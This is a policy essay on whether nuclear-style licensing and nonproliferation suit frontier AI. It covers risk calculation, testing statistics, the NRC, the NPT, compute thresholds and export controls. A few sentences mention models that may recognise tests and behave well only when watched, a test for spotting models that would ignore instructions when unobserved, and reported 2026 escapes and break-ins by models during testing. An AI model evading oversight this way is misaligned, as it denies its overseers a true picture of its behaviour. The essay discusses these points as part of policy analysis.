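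Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a plant will suffer core damage. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each will happen. They then draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works, and use fault trees to calculate how often each system fails. They also estimate how often operators make mistakes.

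Suppose that a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Its two emergency generators both fail one time in 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore power in time one time in ten. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year, or once in 200,000 reactor-years

Analysts do the same for thousands of other sequences and add up the results. They must also account for causes that disable several systems together. Two generators that each fail one time in 30 will both fail about one time in 900 if their failures are unrelated. But at Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the generators at once.

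The United States has about 94 commercial reactors. If each of them exactly met the benchmark, the expected number of core damage events would be:

94 × 1/10,000 = 0.0094 per year, or about one every 106 years

At a rate of roughly one event a century, the chance of at least one in any given hundred years would be about 61%. Most plants also have an estimated risk below the benchmark. Siu and colleagues estimate an average of about one event per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every two centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors.

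The accident record can't confirm such a low figure. American reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years when Siu and colleagues wrote, with one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island. At the benchmark rate, the chance of at least one such accident by then would have been roughly one in three. The record is therefore consistent with the benchmark, but also with a rate several times higher or lower. The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation because the containment building worked, so core damage need not lead to a public disaster.

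### Four conditions that reactors meet

The calculation is possible because a reactor has a fixed design, engineers agree on what counts as an accident and have data on how often parts fail, and only a few companies run reactors. AI meets some of these conditions far more fully than others.

**A fixed design.** The NRC approves a particular reactor at a particular site and scrutinizes later changes. It generally regards a change as small if it adds less than one core damage event per million reactor-years. Every copy of an AI model has identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so in one way a model is more fixed than a reactor. But what the model does also depends on its instructions, the software around it and the tools it can use, all of which customers change constantly. Approval based on tests of a model as a chatbot would be weak evidence that the same model was safe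 with control of a computer or a bank account. Developers can also retrain a model a few weeks after releasing it.

**A defined accident.** Engineers can define core damage by the water level in the reactor or the temperature of the fuel. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparable limits for AI, such as a 1 in 100,000 risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and a 1 in 1,000 risk of an unexpected economic shock. These numbers are only illustrations, and unlike the reactor benchmark, they don't specify a period of time. A 1 in 100,000 risk per year is a different limit from the same risk per model or per company. An economic shock is also much harder to recognise than an overheated reactor core. Some AI accidents would be easier to define, such as a model copying its own weights off the company's computers.

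Deliberate misuse is even harder to include. Siu and colleagues note that published estimates for reactors usually leave out sabotage and other security threats. Misuse is one of the main dangers raised in the AI debate, and its frequency depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and how fast they learn.

**Failure data.** Nuclear plants contain many similar pumps and valves, so engineers can count how often they fail. Siu and colleagues argue that whole plants differ too much for their accident data to be pooled, and that combining the data on components solves the problem. An AI model does not divide into components with known failure rates. This is still true even though research into the inner workings of models has advanced since 2024, when Wasil and colleagues wrote that it had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

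AI meets one condition for nuclear-style licensing, a small number of licensees, as well as nuclear power does, at least for now. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could know them all and inspect each one. It could also order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but this wouldn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

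### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

If engineers can't work out a failure rate from the parts of a system, they have to test the whole system. Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. It needs enough successful trials that a model failing exactly that often would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through them all:

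(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,400 in total if one fails. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, like the one Wasil and colleagues suggest for biological weapons, it needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Nuclear plants also could not show from their operating record alone that they meet the core-damage benchmark. America's 94 reactors would have to run for about 319 years without core damage to show this. Regulators can't wait that long, so they use probabilistic risk assessment.

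AI companies can run large numbers of trials more easily, since software can complete 30,000 in a day, but the result holds only if the trials resemble real use. Asking the same question in 30,000 slightly different ways is closer to one test than to 30,000. Real users include people who search for weak spots, and once one of them finds a trick that works, others copy it. Wasil and colleagues also point to evidence that models can sometimes recognise a test. A model that behaved well only when it recognised one could pass every trial and still be dangerous.

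A failure rate per trial also differs from a failure rate per year. A model that answers a billion requests a day and fails once in 10,000 would fail 100,000 times a day, which might be tolerable if the failures were wrong dates but not if they were recipes for nerve gas. To match the reactor benchmark of one serious accident in 10,000 years, the model could fail no more than once in about 3.7 quadrillion requests, and showing this by testing would take about 11 quadrillion trials. Most requests could never lead to a disaster, so fewer trials would be needed, but nobody knows how many.

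A licensing system doesn't have to rest on such a number. American regulators licensed dozens of reactors before the first full probabilistic risk assessment came out in 1975. They relied on generous safety margins and several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, an approach called defence in depth. An AI regulator could similarly require tight security, monitoring of how people use a model and a reliable way to switch it off, without claiming to know how likely a catastrophe is.

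The 1975 study also revealed a weakness in this approach. Engineers had concentrated on the most dramatic accident, a break in one of the largest cooling pipes, but the study found that small breaks and human error could matter more. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved a stuck valve and operators who misunderstood what was happening. AI regulators who had to rely on judgement could likewise prepare for the most frightening scenario rather than the most likely one.

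### The case for licensing frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for licensing. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. It argues that frontier AI is hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards against misuse are unreliable, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release. A licence can stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it, whereas fines punish a company only after it breaks the rules.

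Anderljung and colleagues would license only the riskiest AI, and only where other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing might be excessive for the models of the time. The escapes from test environments in 2026 have made the danger less hypothetical.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss two licences, one for releasing a model widely and one for developing it. A release licence resembles the approval of a medicine. The argument for a development licence is that a model can cause harm before its release, because someone may steal it or the company may use it internally. Development licences are less common, but they give two examples. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

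A development licence for AI is harder to design than a reactor's construction permit, because engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its drawings, but developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The conditions that Anderljung and colleagues suggest for a development licence therefore concern the developer more than the model, and include protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins.

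The NRC's combined licence is a useful precedent. Before training, an AI regulator could agree with a developer on the tests the finished model must pass and the results that would count as passing. It would then check that the model had met that standard before release. Agreeing on the tests early would make it harder for the developer to choose easy ones after seeing how its model performed.

Wasil and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their work keeps particular risks below limits set by a regulator. Failing to find evidence of danger would not be enough. The evidence could come from the model's answers, its inner workings and how the developer trained it. In one suggested test of whether a company can detect deception, testers would give it a group of models that behave identically, and it would have to pick out those that would ignore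 their instructions if they thought nobody was watching. Developers would also have to show that they had good security, a strong safety culture and emergency plans.

The history of thalidomide shows how requiring companies to prove safety can prevent harm. In 1960 the drug's American distributor applied to the FDA to sell it as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety and did not approve it. She did not have to prove that the drug was harmful, which she could not have done at the time. In countries that allowed it, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

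It isn't clear that any company could meet such a burden for advanced AI. Miotti and Wasil, who want to ban the largest training projects unless developers provide evidence of safety, concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single large project to build highly capable AI hold strictly to the same standard, but acknowledges that watertight proof may be impossible before training. If so, a strict licensing rule would amount to a ban. Some supporters would welcome that, because they think nobody should build a system they can't show to be safe. Others would have to accept weaker evidence and explain how weak it could be before the licence became a formality.

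### General-purpose models and slow reviews

Critics of nuclear comparisons often point out that a reactor has one purpose and AI has countless uses. The NRC can describe a reactor's normal operation and consider what might disturb it, but no regulator could examine everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. Refusing to license an AI model would also sacrifice more benefits. If the NRC turns down a reactor, other power stations can supply the electricity, but turning down a model would block its use in medicine and education along with its dangerous uses.

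Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator could test only for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave ordinary harms to the authorities that already regulate hospitals, banks and employers. Anderljung and colleagues likewise treat frontier regulation as only one part of AI policy. The reply deals fairly well with the problem of countless uses, but not with the losses from refusing a licence, which give the regulator a strong reason to approve models with conditions rather than reject them.

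Slow review is a more serious problem. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which campaigns for advanced reactors, cited NRC estimates of three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven years for separate construction and operating approvals. AI companies often replace their best models within months, so a model reviewed for that long would be obsolete before it was approved.

The NRC is trying to move faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Since 29 April 2026 companies have been able to use a new optional licensing route, which Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes as open to a wider range of reactor technologies. In October the NRC finalised a rule that makes it easier for applicants to use safety work already approved by the Energy Department or the military. Another new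 rule aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). These hearings often used to take several years. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes a further 553-page proposal as possibly the most consequential change in a generation. Anyone who wants to model AI licensing on the NRC must now choose between its older, slower process and the faster one, which has almost no record yet.

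Even six months would be a long time in AI. To avoid the delay, regulators could license the developer instead of each model, as they do with banks, and let it make routine updates without approval. They would review a model separately only if it was much more capable than the last. But someone would have to decide which updates were routine. The NRC can consider how much a change to a reactor raises the frequency of core damage, while AI has no equally good measure.

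### Incumbents and the slump in reactor building

Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen the companies that already lead a market. A large company can afford lawyers and lengthy tests. It may also employ most of the people who understand the technology, which makes it easier for the company to influence its regulator. This worry is plausible, since Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of most of its rivals.

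Reviewing only the largest developers, perhaps those that use the most compute, would spare small companies the expense. A start-up would still need a licence just as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations and a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry. These measures would help, although a company that can raise enough money to train a frontier model can probably also afford a safety review, and would worry more about the cost of delay.

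Critics also argue that licensing stifled nuclear power and would do the same to AI. American utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between the mid-1970s and the 2000s. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance argues that unnecessarily long reviews discourage investors and customers. After Three Mile Island, new safety rules also forced companies to redesign plants they were already building.

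Reactor construction in the United States also slowed because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Even with approval, reactors have not always been built. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. The Vogtle reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, and the owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending billions of dollars. France also required official approval, but it built more than fifty reactors in about two decades, mostly to a few standard designs.

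Licensing probably made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but the evidence doesn't show that it alone caused the slump in construction. An AI regulator could still learn from this by not changing its rules in the middle of a project. It should also weigh the harm from delay, which is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a model that was never released.

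Accidents can hold an industry back too, and its companies suffer for one another's mistakes. In the October 2026 opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are similarly vulnerable to one another's mistakes and should copy the nuclear industry's self-regulation. After Three Mile Island, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute is a good precedent for peer review but a poor argument against licensing, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could always act if peer pressure failed.

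### Aviation and medicines

Nuclear power, aircraft and medicines all need prior approval, but regulators in the three industries ask for quite different evidence.

| | Reactors | Airliners | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Building and running a plant | The design, the factory and each aircraft | Trials on people, then sale for a stated use |
| Main evidence | Safety analysis and calculated accident frequencies | Engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights | Trials on patients |
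| Action after approval | Inspections, shutdown orders | Mandatory repairs, grounding | New warnings, withdrawal from sale |

Aviation is the closest to nuclear power, since engineers know how often aircraft parts fail and can calculate the risk of a crash. It also shows the danger of leaving much of the checking to the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the safety work on the 737 MAX. Boeing made an automatic control system more powerful without updating the safety assessment it had given the regulator. That system pushed the nose down in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would face the same danger if it relied on a developer's own tests and the developer then changed the model.

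AI models resemble medicines more than reactors in how hard it is to predict their effects from their design. Chemists can't work out everything a drug will do in the body from its structure, so companies have to test it on people. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never reviewed, much as customers find new uses for an AI model.

Drug trials have the same statistical limit as AI tests. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none has a particular side effect, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. The FDA accepts this uncertainty and watches for rarer side effects once the medicine is on sale. This approach could work for AI harms that build up gradually, such as bad medical advice, because the regulator would have time to notice and step in. It would work much less well for a model that could help somebody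 start a pandemic. For that kind of danger, the NRC's practice of requiring several independent barriers before a plant starts up is the better precedent, even if nobody can calculate the odds that all of them will fail.

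## Whether nuclear-style nonproliferation suits AI

A licence binds only the companies that a regulator can reach. The United States could refuse to license a dangerous model and still face the same danger a few months later from a model trained abroad or a stolen copy of the American one. Governments had a similar problem with nuclear weapons and responded with nonproliferation, which relies on tracking the materials needed for a bomb. Whether this approach suits AI depends largely on whether inspectors could find something equally useful to track.

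### How inspectors track uranium and plutonium

Inspectors concentrate on materials because getting weapon-grade uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that design and assembly are relatively simple. Both metals are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

The IAEA measures plutonium and uranium in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. If a significant quantity of bomb-ready material goes missing, the agency aims to detect the loss within about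 a month. It allows a year for natural uranium and fresh fuel for ordinary reactors, which a bomb-maker would still have to enrich.

Under nuclear safeguards, a government first tells the International Atomic Energy Agency how much nuclear material it has and where, and hands over the design of each plant. Inspectors check the plant against that design during and after construction, so that nobody can add a hidden route for taking material out.

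The next step is accounting. If a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 350 kg, it should have 450 kg left. If inspectors find 448 kg, the missing 2 kg could be a measurement error or a theft. Small percentage errors matter much more at large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be out by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

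Inspectors therefore don't rely on the accounts alone. They count items, tip cans to test their weight, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. When material goes into storage, they close the container with a seal that shows any tampering, and leave a camera running. If the seal is intact and the footage shows nobody near it, the last count is still valid.

Until the 1990s inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it opened to inspection, and came close to building a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any place in a country and wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. Tips from national intelligence agencies and inconsistencies in governments' reports help inspectors decide where to go. Syria, for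 example, told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the purchases were listed in the shipping papers as being for filtering acid. The agency concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

Baker finds no known major failure under the strongest version of this system. But only a few known attempts at serious cheating have tested such systems, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record.

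### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments first considered a far more ambitious scheme. In March 1946 an American committee whose leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, since a country could switch a peaceful plant to making bombs. If the authority alone could lawfully enrich uranium, any country caught doing so would plainly be cheating. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN that June, adding a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

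The 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed largely over who would go first. The United States, the only country with bombs, would keep them until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign inspectors and stop its own programme. Five days after the plan was presented, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: countries would ban and destroy all bombs, then settle the controls. Moscow also refused to give up its veto in the UN, where the United States could usually outvote it. That July, with the talks under way, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb four years later.

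The NPT succeeded because it let countries that already had bombs keep them and required the others to give up only something they did not yet have. The most valuable thing the countries without bombs got in return was probably some assurance that their neighbours were not building one either. Safeguards exist to provide that assurance.

In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought that China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel might all have nuclear weapons by 1973, according to the magazine Asterisk. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The other four never built any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since Japan and West Germany also had American protection.

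The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the Baruch Plan, but they did agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose burdens fell mainly on countries without the bomb. Similarly, the United States and China might find it easier to keep powerful AI from others than to restrain each other.

### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

The nearest thing in AI to uranium is compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms because they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies make advanced chips. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only the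 Dutch company ASML produces. He also reports that the United States and its democratic allies together account for more than 90% of the value of the supply chain.

Each part of the nuclear system then has a rough counterpart.

| Nuclear weapons | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | A bomb uses up its material, but a chip can train one model after another |
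| Enrichment | A large training run | Bomb-grade enrichment has few peaceful uses, and training has many |
| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability needs |
| Seals and cameras | Monitoring devices built into chips | Researchers are still developing the AI version |
| Swabs for stray particles | None | Software leaves no residue |
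| Finished bomb | Model weights | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |

Chips are reusable, so they resemble the centrifuges that enrich uranium as much as they resemble the uranium. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre still doesn't know what they are being used for.

Suppose that a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. Each of its chips delivers 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half the theoretical maximum of the H100, an Nvidia chip that came out in 2022. The company wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

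10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 23,000 chips

At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $720 million. Including cooling, they would draw roughly 32 megawatts, as much as 27,000 average American homes use. Such a site needs a large grid connection, shows up in satellite images, and is much easier to find than a small enrichment plant. Modern centrifuges that make 25 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year probably need less than one megawatt, and Iran put some of its centrifuges inside a mountain.

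Inspectors who want to control AI through compute have to act before or during training, because there is little left for them to see afterwards. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a fast internet connection could send it abroad in a little over two hours. The recipient would not need 23,000 chips to run the model, since 16 H100s have enough memory.

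### Compute thresholds

Some laws already regulate AI models according to the compute used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither law prohibits developers from exceeding its threshold.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much stricter version. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

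Limits this low are hard to enforce from a distance. With the chips in the example, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 230 chips for 100 days, and they would draw around a third of a megawatt, as many ordinary buildings do. The draft therefore relies on finding the chips. Governments would locate existing chips through company records, intelligence and inspections, track new ones from the factory, and ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster that escapes monitoring would therefore be too small to train a banned model in a reasonable time, though it could still run a stolen one.

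Algorithmic progress is a bigger difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. After six to seven years, 16 of today's chips could produce it in 100 days. Bomb designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but the reduction is far smaller than a thousandfold.

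Scher and colleagues propose that governments also forbid research on more capable general AI, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. As a precedent, the United States restricts the publication of some nuclear research, but scientists worldwide have published AI research openly for decades. Scher and colleagues also expect AI to eventually automate much of this research, and inspectors would then learn less from interviewing people.

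### Export controls without inspections

Export controls are the part of nonproliferation that governments have already applied to AI. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Leadership Network sees a parallel in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for exporting nuclear equipment. The group formed after India's 1974 test of a bomb that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

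American policy on chip exports has changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. In April 2025 officials blocked Nvidia from selling China a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits, then reversed the decision within months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a tiered system, with better terms for partners such as India and Poland and stronger action against smuggling to China. It warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from foreign markets. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also called for stronger enforcement, and suggested promoting American AI services abroad so that other countries would have less reason to build their own computing centres.

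Export controls on AI chips lack the international inspections that accompany nuclear trade. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group generally sell reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. Officials can investigate a chip buyer, but no international agency tracks the chips after they are sold. China has not agreed to the limits and gets nothing in return for them. The controls are a way to stay ahead of a rival, so their success would be weak evidence that countries would accept an AI version of the NPT.

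### An agency, a treaty or a halt

Sam Altman and his co-founders suggested in 2023 that their proposed IAEA for AI could track compute and energy use. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as a model. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, has called for an AI equivalent of the NPT, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The agency and the treaty are separate requests, since the NPT sets most of the rules that the IAEA checks. Without such rules, an AI agency could offer advice and collect information but could not check compliance.

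The IAEA's inspections target countries without nuclear weapons, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains, so an exact copy for AI would inspect every country except the leading AI powers. Restraining the United States and China would require a different nuclear precedent.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification that he says AI thinkers often mix up. The IAEA inspects a country's civilian nuclear programme to confirm that it is civilian. Under arms control treaties, rivals check each other, usually by a method they negotiated in detail. The first American and Soviet treaties relied on satellites to count missiles. On-site inspections came later, and at a few factories each side posted 30 people to watch the exits for banned missiles. Satellites would help less with AI, because a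 data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

Details can also prevent an agreement between rivals. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of on-site inspections each year. Washington wanted seven, Moscow offered three, and they settled for a treaty that allowed underground testing to continue.

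O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would start with the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard, share the benefits with poorer countries, and stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. A country that broke the rules could lose its access to chips. O'Keefe thinks states are too protective of their industries to let an international body regulate them directly, so each would enforce the standard itself, subject to inspections and reviews by other members.

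Other researchers favour what they call NPT+, which combines nonproliferation with rules about use. Some countries would forgo the most dangerous AI, and those that had it would accept limits on what they did with it. Supporters doubt that national rules can survive a race between countries, and say only this combination has a strong record with technologies of military importance. They concede that it may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. In that case, they would turn to restrictions on development that other countries can verify.

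Scher and colleagues go furthest, since their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A council led by the United States and China would run the system, and members could use sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They list drawbacks of their plan, including lost benefits, the risk of espionage and the end of the American lead. They admit that the political will does not exist, so they propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

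### Copies and open-weight models

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the most direct case against these plans in the AI Frontiers article. They describe nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They argue that chips do not meet that test. Smugglers have already moved large numbers to China, companies such as TSMC have only a temporary lead, and controls give other countries a reason to develop substitutes. They add that better algorithms can make up for weaker chips, and that people can copy knowledge without limit.

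Nuclear knowledge has spread too. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. But a buyer still needed uranium and years of work, and Libya never got a plant running. Someone who copies an AI model's weights, by contrast, already has the finished model.

Open-weight models make theft unnecessary. Klyman and Piliero point out that many models a generation behind the best are free to download, and that users can cheaply remove their safeguards with extra training. By estimates from late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months overall and six to seven months in cybersecurity. By contrast, a second country got the bomb four years after the first American test in 1945, and a fifth got it 19 years after that test.

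If those lags hold, keeping closed models secure would delay the spread of a new ability by only a few months, though that could still be useful. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain time and say the question is how to use it. Six months would be long enough for software companies to fix some of the flaws a new model could find, but too short to prepare for a new kind of biological weapon.

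Controls may still be possible despite the short lag, because few companies can train such open-weight models and most of the best ones come from China. Those companies also need large numbers of chips, so the compute controls that Sastry and colleagues describe could apply to them. An agreement that included China could restrict the release of the most dangerous models, but even strict American rules would not affect the main supply of open-weight models without China's participation. No agreement could recall models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. AI models already have some dangerous abilities. Some broke into outside computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026.

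### No line between civil and military AI

Nuclear inspectors look for particular activities that a peaceful programme does not need. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel and never enrich uranium to bomb grade, and the United States has agreements with almost 50 countries on roughly that basis. Klyman and Piliero see no similar division between peaceful and dangerous activities in AI, because a system that helps a chemist design a medicine could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Horowitz and Kahn say that AI is not itself a weapon, and that its most common uses will probably be commercial.

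The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is not entirely clear. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be rearranged to make bomb material, as Baker notes, and enriching uranium for a reactor already takes most of the work of enriching it for a bomb. Countries therefore need safeguards. But an AI inspector would have a harder job, because no measurement of a model corresponds to the percentage of uranium-235 in a sample. Testers can look for specific dangerous abilities, but they cannot be sure of finding them all.

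In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes against the nuclear comparison, Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda call AI a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Because AI can be improved, an inspection or a licence would go out of date, whereas a sealed can of plutonium stays as the inspector left it.

As with licensing, mistaken limits would do more harm for AI than for nuclear power. Supporters of compute controls try to limit this harm by targeting only the largest users. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power, and they would exempt small-scale computing. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But their ban on larger training runs would still prevent better general models, which might have helped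 doctors and scientists.

### Private developers and their secrets

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and kept control of them, whereas private companies lead AI development. In 2023 firms produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, partly for this reason, experts at its February 2026 meeting doubted that an IAEA-style model would apply to AI. AI companies, unlike warhead makers, also have commercial reasons to spread their products widely.

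Private ownership has not stopped nuclear inspections, however. Companies own most of Japan's reactors, and the government makes them keep the records that the IAEA checks. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that uninspected American competitors would gain an advantage. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA. A similar offer to open American data centres might reassure other countries that host inspectors at theirs.

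O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace would work best if private companies did most frontier AI development, because a government can regulate a company more easily than its own secret programme. On that view, national AI projects modelled on the Manhattan Project would make nonproliferation harder.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Model weights are valuable and easy to copy, so companies have good reason to keep inspectors away from their computers. Yonadav Shavit has proposed a possible solution in which each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later show inspectors which training run produced the fingerprints, and the inspectors could check the claim by repeating small parts of the run on computers that both sides trusted.

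Baker argues that methods like this could reduce the secrecy problem to one that governments have managed before. Nearly all countries disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards do. But his argument covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and he assumes that engineers will finish developing secure methods. O'Keefe notes that nobody knows how well chip-based checks would withstand a government determined to defeat them.

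### Disagreement about the danger

After Hiroshima, everybody knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Horowitz and Kahn argue that nonproliferation depends on this unique consensus about the danger, which AI lacks. The experts at the February meeting also described AI's risks as uncertain and spread across many uses. Governments disagree about whether to worry most about extinction, terrorism, lost jobs or falling behind. Treaty members must agree on what they want to prevent so that inspectors know what counts as a violation.

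Agreement on nuclear weapons was also slow. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and Baker credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with convincing leaders to do more. A frightening AI incident could have a similar effect. Klyman and Piliero hope that governments will act without one, and waiting for a disaster would be unwise because the harm might spread before governments could agree on a treaty.

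Baker and Panda both recommend preparing in the meantime. Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one, and that inspections covered research reactors before they covered a country's whole programme. Panda wants technical work to continue even when political prospects look poor. In 1988, for example, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure nuclear explosions together, two years before their governments ratified the treaties limiting such tests. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between nuclear verification experts and AI experts.

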